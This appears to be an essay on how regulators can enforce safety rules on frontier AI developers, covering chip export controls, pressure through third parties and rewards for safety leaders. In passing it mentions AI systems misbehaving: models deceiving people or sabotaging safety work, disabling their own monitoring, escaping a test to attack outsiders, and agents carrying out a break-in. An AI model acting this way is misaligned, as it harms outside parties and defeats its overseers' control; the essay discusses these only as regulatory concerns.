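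Controls on chips are harder to escape by relocating, because every frontier developer needs chips and American export law covers most of the best ones. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extended these controls to computing that customers rent remotely. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

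According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires suppliers to get a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries, or to their subsidiaries. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between buildings. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner transfers them or changes their use. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

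The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in several proposals for regulating frontier models. A Chinese developer therefore couldn't train a frontier model in one place without exceeding the limit.

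The same rule could make it harder for an American developer to leave, depending on the destination. It requires licenses for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies with American parents. A developer that moved its parent company to Singapore would lose that exemption, while one that moved to London would not face this license requirement.

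Chip controls have other weaknesses as a tool for safety regulation. The current rule is about rivalry with China, and officials couldn't simply use it to punish an American company that skipped a safety test. The controls also belong to one government, which might protect its own developers from other countries' regulators, and they take longer to affect a company that already has its chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removed an export classification for model weights that officials had earlier decided not to enforce. A developer could therefore train a model in the United States and release it from abroad without a license under that classification.

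Developers would gain less by relocating if governments agreed on their rules. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) advised Britain to keep its rules consistent with American and European ones where possible, and to give companies incentives to comply. This is sensible advice for a country whose market is too small to set terms alone. New York and California already have similar laws, so a developer would gain little by moving its headquarters from one to the other.

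Tax policy shows how such an agreement can work and how it can weaken. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent. If one country charged less, others could collect the difference, so a few holdouts couldn't undermine the agreement. In 2025 the United States won a promise from the other G7 countries to exempt American multinationals from important parts of the system. An AI agreement could work similarly, with each member barring models that had not passed the common tests. It would face the same pressure for exemptions, since most of the leading developers are American. It also wouldn't stop a developer from publishing a model's weights in a country outside the agreement.

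## Escalation through third parties

A developer that moves its headquarters abroad still depends on chip suppliers, customers, funders and staff. They can put pressure on it when a regulator lacks the power to act or doesn't use it. Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 theory accounted for regulators that are reluctant to act, and Braithwaite later extended it to regulators that lack the power.

### Three rights for a third player

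The close contact that helps a regulator and a firm cooperate also makes regulatory capture easier. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed tripartism, which gives a public interest group three rights. The group and all its members can see the information the regulator has, the group can take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and it can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

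In a unionized factory, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, ask questions at the closing meeting and receive a copy of the report. If the inspector declined to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative could pursue the case instead.

A group with these rights can punish the firm directly, so a firm that has won over its regulator still risks punishment if it cheats. The group can also punish the regulator for failing to act, for example by exposing a lenient settlement. Ayres and Braithwaite took the idea of punishing the regulator from Axelrod, whose simulations suggested that compliance becomes much more stable when players also punish those who fail to punish.

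In the illustrative game, with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, the agency starts to tolerate cheating once it gives the firm's interests a weight of more than 0.2. Suppose a group exposes every evasion the agency overlooks, and each exposure reduces the agency's payoff by 3. The agency then tolerates cheating only if 10 times the weight is more than 2 + 3, so the threshold rises to 0.5. If cheating is worth 30 to the firm instead of 10, the same exposure raises the threshold only from about 0.07 to 0.17.

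The group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms might be good at defending a law on car quality, and flour millers at challenging a cozy arrangement that keeps wheat expensive. By the same logic, businesses that build products on AI models could be useful watchdogs on reliability, though perhaps not on catastrophic risk.

The right to information is hard to apply to frontier AI. A regulator's files might describe a developer's security flaws or include test results that would help someone make a biological weapon, and no group could safely share these with all its members. The regulator could show this material to a few vetted representatives and publish the rest of its files. But the other members would then have to trust those representatives, which is the problem tripartism was meant to solve.

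Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism "purely theoretical" in their 1991 paper *Tripartism*. In their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, they warn that legal rights alone do little for a group without money or expertise, and they want the state to pay for technical advisers.

### Partners for a weak regulator

Poor countries often can't punish a powerful corporation by themselves. Braithwaite's online summary gives this as the reason for networked escalation, in which a regulator adds partners at each step. Braithwaite credits the idea to Peter Drahos, who wrote about drug patents in *Intellectual property and pharmaceutical markets* (2004). Between 1986 and 1993, the drug company Pfizer and a few other corporations used the same technique. They recruited ever wider circles of allies, which helped get American standards of patent protection into a trade agreement among more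 than a hundred states.

Braithwaite's 2005 working paper *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, which became a 2006 article, presents escalation through third parties as a pyramid. At the base, the state relies on firms to regulate themselves. If that fails, it enlists two partners, such as a profession and a campaign group, then two more, and so on. A developing country's aviation regulator might enlist the US Federal Aviation Administration against an airline that ignored safety standards.

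*Regulatory Capitalism* (Braithwaite, 2008) describes British nursing home inspectors who had little money and weak legal powers. When they published scathing reports online, banks became reluctant to lend to the homes. In the chemical industry, a self-regulation scheme made large companies answerable for how the small firms they traded with used their products. The state couldn't regularly visit all those small firms, but the large companies already dealt with them.

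In both examples the partner was much stronger than the firm under pressure. A bank can ruin a nursing home by refusing a loan. A frontier AI developer may be worth more than its bank, and it and its partners may depend on each other equally.

### Garment factories in Bangladesh

The best-documented example of escalation through third parties comes from the clothing industry. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, unions and campaign groups negotiated a binding safety agreement with clothing brands. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, one of those groups, 217 brands promised to make their suppliers carry out repairs, to help suppliers that couldn't afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any that missed the deadlines.

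The agreement, known as the Accord, used a three-step pyramid. If a factory resisted, it first received a notice from the brands it supplied, and then a formal warning. If it still refused, every brand in the agreement had to stop buying from it. A factory that made real progress moved back down the pyramid.

With about a year of the original agreement left, the trade magazine ISHN reported that inspectors had found more than 118,500 hazards in about 1,800 factories and that owners had corrected 79 percent of them. Thirty-two factories with structural failures had closed. No worker had died in a fire or collapse at an inspected factory. The repairs are good evidence that the threat worked, but a few years without a disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza prove little because such disasters are rare.

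Factory owners then fought back, with the government's support. In 2020 a new council took over the inspections, with owners on its board. The unions' share of the votes fell from half under the Accord to a third. *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by Clean Clothes Campaign and two other campaign groups, counted how many factories the council moved to the upper steps.

| Year | Factories formally warned | Factories cut off |
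|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not given | 24 |
| 2022 | 99 | 17 |
| 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| 2024, to October | 18 | 5 |

Fewer factories might have needed punishing as safety improved, but the council had also loosened its rules. It gave extra time to factories that showed "willingness/cooperativeness" or had fixed 90 percent of their original problems, even when the remaining problems included a missing fire alarm. Minutes of a 2023 board meeting record that it had become "much easier" for factories to move back down.

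The three campaign groups argue that leniency based on attitude, which responsive regulation usually recommends, exposed inspectors to pressure from powerful owners. They say inspectors had been safer when they could tell owners that the rules left them no choice. All three groups helped to create the Accord and want the council's governance restructured, so they aren't neutral. Their export records, which are harder to dismiss, show that more than three-quarters of the factories the council cut off were still shipping goods over 60 days later, and that at least 13 were still supplying brands that had promised to stop buying.

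### The partners an AI regulator could enlist

An AI regulator has many possible partners, and most of them have something to lose by helping.

| Third party | What it can withhold or reveal | Reason to act | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing capacity, and records of its use | Legal liability and reputation | They sell to developers and often own shares in them |
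| Insurers | Cover against lawsuits | Avoiding large claims | They want premiums, and may prefer to keep problems quiet |
| Investors | New money and votes | Protecting their shares from a scandal | They profit from fast releases |
| Large customers | Contracts, and reports of failures | Their own security | Their work depends on the model |
| App stores | Access to phone users | Legal duties and reputation | They earn commissions, and Google sells a competing model |
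| Auditors | Approval, and findings about safety tests | Professional reputation | The developer usually pays them |
| State attorneys general | Lawsuits, and documents obtained through them | Legal duty and voters | Local jobs and their own careers |
| Campaign groups | Public support, and analysis of published documents | Their cause | Donors and the need for publicity |
| Employees | Their work and inside knowledge | Conscience | Their pay and shares |

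Computing suppliers could fill a gap in the official pyramid by refusing to add capacity for a developer. This would in effect limit the developer's growth, which neither European nor American regulators have clear power to do. The US export rule of November 2026 already requires chip suppliers to check where their products go, so a government can enlist suppliers if it makes their role a legal duty.

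Companies that supply computing to frontier AI developers are unlikely to refuse them service voluntarily. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell computing, but Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Suppose a supplier owns 10 percent of a developer worth $1.2 trillion and makes $3 billion a year by serving it. If refusing service cut the developer's value by a tenth, the supplier would lose $12 billion on its shares as well as the $3 billion a year.

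A developer's executives can also own shares in its suppliers. Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026) reported that watchdog groups had asked California's attorney general to examine senior OpenAI leaders' investments in Cerebras, a chip company with a large supply deal, arguing that they could be undisclosed self-dealing. The self-dealing is only an allegation, but a supplier partly owned by its customer's executives would be an awkward choice to enforce rules against that customer.

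Insurers seem more independent because they lose money when a developer causes harm, but their losses are capped at the policy limit. With a $300 million limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster adds only $30,000 to the insurer's expected costs, although the expected harm to society is $100 million. The insurer therefore has more reason to focus on ordinary lawsuits. Insurers might also leave the market, and one that excludes every developer gives none of them a reason to be safer. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some corporate policies.

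Investors and customers have put heavy pressure on frontier developers, but not to be more careful. Some of OpenAI's funding depended on its becoming a more conventional business, and the Defense Department excluded Anthropic for limiting military uses of its models. A regulator that relies on a developer's customers to press for safety may find that those customers want fewer safeguards.

App stores have a narrower role, but a regulator has tried to enlist them in a small-scale case of networked escalation. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner told the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop sending users' data to China unlawfully or to withdraw its app in Germany. In June, after DeepSeek had done neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to block it. Removal would make the app harder to get, but people could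 still use the model through a website, and businesses could still build on it.

Auditors can see information the public can't, including failed tests. Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows the risk of letting a company choose and pay its own auditor. The regulator could assign auditors and charge the developer, so that an auditor who reported bad news wouldn't lose the next contract.

State attorneys general have been the most active third parties so far. California and Florida have sued OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General says a coalition of 15 states is demanding answers about the Hugging Face break-in. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, the business and Sam Altman as defendants. According to Fortune (2026), the state alleges that they ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

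A state that doesn't host a developer's headquarters has little to fear if the developer threatens to move, so it can sue more freely than California can. But 15 states can each demand a penalty for the same event, and a developer that satisfied one state would still face demands from the others.

### Employees and rewards for informers

Employees can witness misconduct that outsiders cannot, such as managers skipping a test. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Reporting can still end a career, and many employees own shares that would lose value in a scandal. Former employees have less to lose, and in April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that its nonprofit should keep control of the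 company.

Braithwaite favors paying informers. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf, after giving the Justice Department a chance to take over the case. The informer gets 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 30 percent if the informer wins alone. The government recovered more than $12 billion this way between 1986 and 2003, mostly from health care and defense companies. Most of the informers were middle or senior managers at the companies they accused.

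Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act currently offers whistleblowers a financial reward. If they offered a share of the penalty, the incentive to report would depend on the penalty's size. A quarter of SB 53's $1 million maximum is $250,000, which might not cover what a senior engineer would lose by leaving. Fifteen percent of the largest European fine on a company with $70 billion in revenue would be $315 million. A reward that large could tempt someone to let a violation grow before reporting it, so the law might cap rewards and pay more for early warnings.

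### Complaints in Europe and California

The EU has given third parties three ways to raise concerns with its AI Office, whose new powers took effect in August 2026 (Yicai, 2026). Any person or organization can report a suspected violation within the office's exclusive remit. Companies that build on another developer's model can complain if that developer's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity falls short. People who work with AI developers can report violations through a confidential tool.

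Officials need channels through which third parties can report problems. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. A business that builds on a model might notice a security problem months before an examiner, but it may hesitate to report a supplier it can't easily replace.

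These channels fall well short of tripartism. A person who complains cannot see the office's files, join its discussions with the developer, or enforce the law if the office does nothing.

California gives campaign groups even less, as an early dispute over SB 53 shows. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which SB 53 forbids. In February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The group said the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

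OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another campaign group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

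The Midas Project got OpenAI to explain publicly how it read the rule, using only documents that anyone could download. A seat in negotiations would have let the group raise the question before the release, and a right to sue would have let it ask a judge to settle what the framework meant. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so a developer that persuades that office not to act faces little other risk under the law.

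A right to sue would also have drawbacks. Developers write their own frameworks, and a developer that expected lawsuits over every sentence would probably make fewer firm promises. It could help to adopt Braithwaite's suggestion that courts dismiss a private case if the public agency has already taken action consistent with its published policy. A developer would then have a reason to settle early with the regulator. Companies might also lobby for a well-funded regulator, to keep campaigners out of court.

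### Pressure without a hearing

A regulator that fines a company normally has to give reasons and face an appeal, whereas a bank that refuses a loan does not. If an official privately told a cloud company that a developer was dangerous, the developer could lose its computing supply without learning why. Large suppliers that also build AI models might welcome the excuse to weaken a competitor, and suppliers that jointly refused to serve the developer could break competition law.

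The regulator could reduce this danger by giving the developer a chance to reply, then publishing its findings before asking anyone to act on them. Emergencies would need a shorter procedure. The duty to cut off a developer should also come from a law or contract that defines what triggers it, as it did in Bangladesh.

Involving third parties also makes forgiveness harder. In the repeated game, a firm reforms because it expects to regain the regulator's trust. A regulator can withdraw its own order, but it can't make customers return or an insurer renew a policy. The Accord handled this by binding all the brands to the same steps for both imposing and lifting penalties. Without such an agreement, enlisting more partners makes the punishment harsher but also harder to end, so the developer has less to gain by reforming.

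### When the partners are captured

Like regulators, third parties can come to serve the firms they watch. In January 2026, OpenAI and the child safety group Common Sense Media merged their competing California ballot proposals on chatbots. The group's chief executive called the merged measure "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). The group may have won real concessions, or it may have given up a stricter rule to avoid an expensive campaign. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action raises a similar doubt, because a group that depends on one developer's money may go easy on that developer.

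Ayres and Braithwaite want the guardian's role to be contestable, meaning that other groups can compete for it and members can vote out leaders who grow too friendly with the industry. They also want information about regulatory deals to be open to many groups. A guardian that made a bad deal would then risk losing its place to a rival. They prefer this to adding a guardian to watch each guardian, which would never end.

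The possibility of a challenge may sometimes be enough to give a third party influence. In the early 1980s, an Australian consumer federation could afford to send representatives to only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. It turned down seats on other committees but asked for their drafts and minutes. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, the standards body kept the federation informed because it expected trouble if the federation later discovered something it hadn't been told.

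Ayres and Braithwaite borrowed the idea of contestable guardianship from the economics of contestable markets, where the threat of a new competitor keeps prices down, and they admit that few real markets work this way. Entry would also be hard in AI oversight. A rival group would need people who could judge a safety test, and possibly security clearances. Some competition already exists. The Midas Project and Encode each criticized OpenAI's reading of its framework, which they could examine because it was public.

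Bangladesh is a useful test of this reply. The inspection council published its minutes and each factory's status, and campaign groups used them, along with customs data, to show how enforcement had weakened. But the unions had only a third of the votes and couldn't reverse the decline, which suggests that contestability needs more than publicity. A group that watches an AI regulator should be able to challenge a suspicious decision in court, and no developer should have a vote on whether its own case moves up the pyramid.

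## Rewards for developers that lead on safety

Penalties give a developer no reason to do better than the law requires. If one company finds a reliable way to stop its models from disabling their own monitoring, the regulator would like other developers to adopt it. Nothing in the enforcement pyramid leads them to do so, but rewards might. Braithwaite argued against rewards in 2002 but included them in responsive regulation theory in 2007.

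### The case against rewards

Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argued that rewards work well in markets but are less useful to regulators than punishments. Companies could try to rig a market to win customers' money, but a new competitor can usually undo the scheme, so most find it easier to make a good product. A company that wants a regulator's reward has to fool only one agency. Braithwaite's claim about markets excluded those dominated by a few sellers, as frontier AI is, so even customers may reward safety less reliably than Braithwaite's argument implies.

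Illinois ran a program from 1985 to 1992 that paid nursing homes more for better quality. It won a national award for innovation in government. One standard called for homelike rooms, and inspectors measured this partly by counting pictures on the walls. Braithwaite and colleagues found walls covered with photographs of movie stars, often torn from the same magazine, and plants rented for the inspection. Homes also had to meet a certain number of care goals every three months, so staff set easy ones. When someone proposed a new goal after a home had met its quota, the manager would put it off until the next period. An AI developer could likewise delay a safety improvement until the next round of rewards.

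Another argument is that people resist being controlled, even with money. This extends the principle of minimal sufficiency, and Braithwaite and colleagues cite more than 100 studies in support. But they acknowledge that people resist punishments more than rewards. Resistance to control therefore explains why a regulator's reward might work less well than a customer's, but not why a fine would work better than either.

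Rewards in the middle of an enforcement pyramid also give firms a reason to refuse earlier requests. Suppose a repair costs $10 million, and the regulator first asks the firm to make it, then offers $5 million if the firm refuses. A calculating firm will always refuse the first request. Replacing the offer with a fine removes this incentive.

Braithwaite thought rewards could work at the base of the pyramid if officials could easily measure the result and the recipients were much weaker than the regulator. Lower taxes on unleaded gasoline met both conditions, because drivers could hardly redesign their cars to exploit the tax. Rewards for frontier AI developers would meet neither condition, because officials cannot easily measure safety and the developers are not much weaker than the regulator.

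The best evidence for rewards in nursing homes is an experiment in San Diego that matched 36 homes in pairs and randomly offered incentive payments to one home in each pair. Death and hospitalization rates were lower in the homes offered incentives. But those homes also received more money in total, which could have paid for extra staff, so the experiment can't show that the incentive itself caused the improvement.

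Braithwaite always made an exception for praise. In the Australian research, nursing homes improved more after visits from inspectors who praised them a lot, even when the researchers controlled for other factors. Praise costs nothing, and managers are less likely to see it as an attempt to control them.

### A second pyramid

In their 2007 book on aged care, Braithwaite and colleagues kept money out of the enforcement pyramid and put it in a separate, strengths-based pyramid. Inspectors would use the enforcement pyramid to fix problems and the strengths-based pyramid to expand what a care home already did well.

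| Level | Enforcement pyramid | Strengths-based pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Education and persuasion about a problem | Education and persuasion about a strength |
| Second | Shame for inaction | Informal praise for progress |
| Third | Sanctions to deter | A prize or grant |
| Fourth | Escalated sanctions | Larger prizes or grants |
| Top | "Capital punishment", such as losing a license | An "Academy Award" |

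Prizes go to the best performers, whose methods may set a new standard for the industry. Grants go mostly to firms that start out weak but have already begun to improve. A firm that lets a problem grow gets neither and still faces sanctions. This removes the incentive to delay improvements until paid to make them, as long as officials can tell a firm that is improving from one that is only pretending to. To make cheating harder, Braithwaite and colleagues want outside consultants to survey residents, independent academics to check the evidence, and residents, staff and families to comment on each proposed award.

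The claim that two pyramids work better than one was presented as a hypothesis, with little explanation of how leaders get laggards to follow. In AI, laggards have followed a leader at least once without a formal reward. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google published theirs within a year, and California's SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, because the British government had also asked companies for safety policies before its 2023 AI summit. Publishing a safety framework is also easier to copy than making a model safe.

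Turning a leader's practice into a legal minimum can also discourage companies from going beyond the rules. A company that expects every voluntary test to become compulsory may stop volunteering, unless it thinks the new rule will hurt its competitors more than itself.

The legal scholar Jonathan Kolieb combined the two approaches into one "regulatory diamond" in *When to punish, when to persuade and when to reward* (2015). The legal minimum runs across the diamond's widest part. "Compliance regulation" sits below it, with sanctions that grow more severe toward the bottom, and "aspirational regulation" sits above it, with encouragement that grows toward the top. In this model, a firm should earn no reward for merely obeying the law, and law is only one part of regulation.

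An official who places a whole company at one point on Kolieb's diamond may misjudge it, because a company can lead in one area and break the rules in another. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that failed the company's safety tests, and California sued OpenAI over a break-in by its agents. A regulator using two separate pyramids could praise the decision to shelve the model and still seek penalties for the break-in. Officials can do the same with the diamond if they place each practice on it separately.

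### Two American programs

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. A workplace applies, and officials visit to judge its safety system. The highest status, Star, also requires injury rates below the industry average. OSHA then exempts the workplace from routine inspections but still investigates deaths, serious accidents and complaints.

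OSHA has reported that participating workplaces have 52 percent fewer serious injuries than the average for their industries. But the program admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates, which could produce that result even if the program had no effect. Suppose injury rates in an industry are spread evenly between 0 and 6 per 100 workers, with an average of 3. The workplaces with below-average rates would average 1.5, or 50 percent lower, before they joined. A fairer test would admit qualified applicants by lottery and compare the winners with the losers.

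In a 2009 report on the programs, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that membership had grown from 1,039 workplaces to 2,174 in five years. Workers had died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008, and OSHA's program files on those sites didn't record how its regional staff had responded. Some sites stayed in the programs although they were no longer exemplary, including one where inspectors had found seven serious violations. A regulator that has publicly called a company a leader may find it embarrassing to withdraw the title.

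The EPA started a similar program, Performance Track, in 2000. To join, a facility needed a good compliance record and a formal system for managing its environmental effects, and it had to promise specific improvements over three years. In return it got public recognition, some relief from paperwork and a low priority for routine inspections. More than 500 facilities joined.

In 2007 the agency's inspector general examined 30 members and found that only two had met all their commitments. Most had better compliance records and lower toxic releases than their industries' averages, but some did worse. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash concluded in *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014) that the program did not reliably identify the best environmental performers. Members stood out instead for their readiness to deal with government and community groups. A voluntary program for AI developers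 could easily select the companies with the largest policy teams rather than those with the best safety practices.

The rewards were probably too small to change plants' behavior much. Blundell and colleagues' estimates from the Clean Air Act data imply that avoiding every inspection would have been worth about $12,700 a year to a typical compliant plant. That might persuade a compliant plant to apply for the rewards, but it wouldn't pay for new equipment.

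In December 2008 the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the EPA had admitted companies to Performance Track despite their poor environmental records. The agency's new administrator, Lisa Jackson, ended the program the following March. Performance Track lost its value because the public could no longer trust its label, which was the main benefit of membership. The evidence doesn't show that the program made pollution worse.

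### Rewards for AI developers

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives some support for rewards. It uses a game-theoretic model of an AI race in which developers can punish unsafe competitors or help safe ones move faster. Strong punishment can suppress useful innovation, so the paper favors rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is. The model is highly simplified, and the case for rewards depends on how much weight one gives to slower innovation. If a mistake could be catastrophic, uncertainty about the risk is also a reason for caution.

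Governments and others have offered or proposed several rewards for AI developers.

| Reward | Who decides that a developer leads | What happens if it falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter treatment of EU code signatories | Nobody, since a developer qualifies by signing | The Commission can investigate, and has less reason to reduce a fine |
| Protection from lawsuits | A private certifier with a government license | The certifier can withdraw the protection |
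| Government contracts | The agency that buys the model | The agency can cancel the contract, if it has a substitute |
| Faster review | The agency that reviews models | The developer's next model gets an ordinary review |
| Public rankings | Whoever publishes the ranking | The developer gets a lower grade in the next edition |

### Benefits for signing the European code

The European Commission said in 2025 that it would supervise signatories of the EU's code of practice mainly by checking whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and they can expect more requests for information. Under the act, the Commission must also consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine. A company that signs only one chapter gets the benefits only for that chapter. The Commission promised that, for the first year, it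 would not treat signatories as having broken the code if they were still implementing it in good faith.

These benefits reward companies for being willing to cooperate rather than for leading on safety, because every signatory accepts the same commitments and the safest gets nothing extra. The benefits are still useful if they save officials time. For example, the AI Office's small staff can compare six companies' evidence more quickly if it is all in the same format.

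A smaller fine can also weaken deterrence. If a developer with revenue of $70 billion could gain $1 billion by skipping a test, the chance of punishment needed to deter it would be 48 percent with the maximum fine and 63 percent with a 25 percent discount. Yet lighter supervision would make detection less likely. The Commission could avoid this by discounting fines for honest mistakes but not for concealed violations.

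### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much larger reward. A government commission would license private organizations to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these organizations, submit to a yearly audit, and receive a certificate. In exchange, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could no longer sue the developer for damages.

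A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when an internal model escapes a test and attacks outsiders. It therefore would not have shielded OpenAI from suits over the Hugging Face break-in. Ball also suggests that a legislature could withhold full protection for very large harms, for example those above $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts could presume that a certified developer had been careful and let victims try to prove otherwise.

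Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operator isn't liable when criminals use it for fraud. Relying on lawsuits would let judges and juries with no special expertise write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases came to court. It would also compensate victims inefficiently, since they receive only about half of the money awarded in such suits, compared with an estimated 85 percent under a federal program for vaccine injuries. But Ball's proposal doesn't include a similar compensation fund, so a person harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model might get nothing if the customer had no money.

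Protecting certified developers from lawsuits also removes one of their reasons to be careful. Suppose misuse would cost a developer $200 million a year in lawsuits, and a new filter costing $30 million would cut that by a quarter. An unprotected developer would install the filter because it saves $50 million in lawsuits. A certified developer is already shielded from those lawsuits, so it would install the filter only if the certifier's standard required it.

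Certifiers might keep their standards low to attract developers, who would compare them on cost. Ball answers that careful developers would avoid a lax certifier, because if the government revoked its license for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose protection. With half a dozen developers and two certifiers, however, one revocation could strip three companies of protection because one of them did something wrong. The other two would fight it, and officials might well decide that the sanction was too drastic to use. A commission that could also fine a certifier, or bar it from taking new clients, would have milder sanctions to use first.

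How certifiers earn their money also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models two ways for a government to pay private AI regulators. Under "bounty" incentives, a regulator earns a reward only when it catches an unsafe company. This attracts regulators when unsafe conduct is common, but they earn nothing once companies behave safely. Under "vigilant" incentives, the government pays all regulators, as an investment in deterrence. Vigilant incentives seem better for rare and catastrophic violations, because a certifier might have to keep looking for years without finding one.

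### Contracts, faster reviews and rankings

Government contracts can reward safety only if agencies weigh it when choosing suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic now earns that much revenue in less than a day, so the money alone would hardly change how it tests its models. Losing access to government work can still affect a company's reputation and its other customers. But in 2026 the Defense Department used that power to punish Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, and developers might conclude that caution will lose them contracts.

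Faster review could be worth much more. Suppose a new model will raise a developer's $70 billion annual revenue by 20 percent, or about $38 million a day. Cutting a 30-day review to 10 days would then be worth about $770 million, more than a third of the maximum European fine. Officials could also withdraw this reward easily, by giving the developer's next model an ordinary review.

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration chose nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, for a trial in which it would assess each company and then review its medical software more quickly. It ended the trial in 2022 and concluded that a full program would need a new law. For frontier AI, a developer's good record is weak evidence that its new model is safe, because the model may have abilities that no earlier one had. A regulator could instead review trusted developers' models first, but run the same tests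 on them as on everyone else's.

Private groups can rank developers on safety without government involvement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. In July 2025 the highest grade was Anthropic's C+, followed by a C for OpenAI and a C− for Google DeepMind. Grading on a fixed scale has the advantage that even the top-ranked developer can receive a poor grade.

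Rankings have changed behavior in health care. New York began publishing death rates for heart surgery, and the rate fell by 41 percent between 1989 and 1992, after adjusting for how ill the patients were, according to research that Braithwaite and colleagues review. Another study found that deaths within 30 days fell by 33 percent in New York, compared with 19 percent nationally, so part of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Patients rarely used such rankings, and doctors seldom discussed them with patients. Hospitals seem to have responded because they cared about their reputations. Researchers at AI developers probably care about their reputations too.

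The side effects are worrying for AI. In Pennsylvania, which had a similar system, two-thirds of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on high-risk patients. A ranking that counted failed safety tests against developers would similarly discourage them from running difficult tests. The ranking could instead be based on how difficult the tests were and what the developer did after a failure.

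### Large firms and good paperwork

Rewards can strengthen the companies that need help least. If certification cost $20 million a year, a developer with $70 billion in revenue would spend 0.03 percent of it on certification, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. The smaller company would have to either pay or face lawsuits from which certification protected its larger competitors. The grants in the strengths-based pyramid are meant to correct this kind of imbalance, and a regulator could give small developers free testing instead of cash. Few small companies train frontier models, so a program that covered only those models might do limited damage to competition.

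Developers that publish their models' weights have a harder problem because, as Ball notes, they often can't monitor how people use their models. Ball suggests that these developers could have their own certifiers and standards. That would keep the market open, but it could mean an easier standard for the models that a regulator can't recall. If a required safeguard is impossible for an open model, the certifier should have to show that the model is safe enough without it.

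Rewards may also lead companies to improve their documents rather than their safety. Nursing homes in Illinois did this, and Braithwaite and colleagues cite three studies in which paying doctors for preventive care increased how much care they recorded but not how much they gave. Checking such claims also takes inspectors' time. An AI regulator that paid for safety frameworks and test reports would have to assign some of its few experts to auditing them.

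Surprise tests would be harder to prepare for. The EU's AI Office can already test models in secret, and it could base rewards on those results. A regulator could also wait a year or two before giving a reward, to allow time for hidden failures to be discovered.

A prize for safety methods that competitors adopt would be even harder to win with paperwork alone, because another company would have to spend its own money on the method. It would also directly reward the spread of good practice. Ball warns that developers may break competition law if they share information about such methods with each other, so the regulator or a certifier would have to pass it on. A company worth a trillion dollars wouldn't care much about the prize money, but the engineers who invented the method might care about the recognition.
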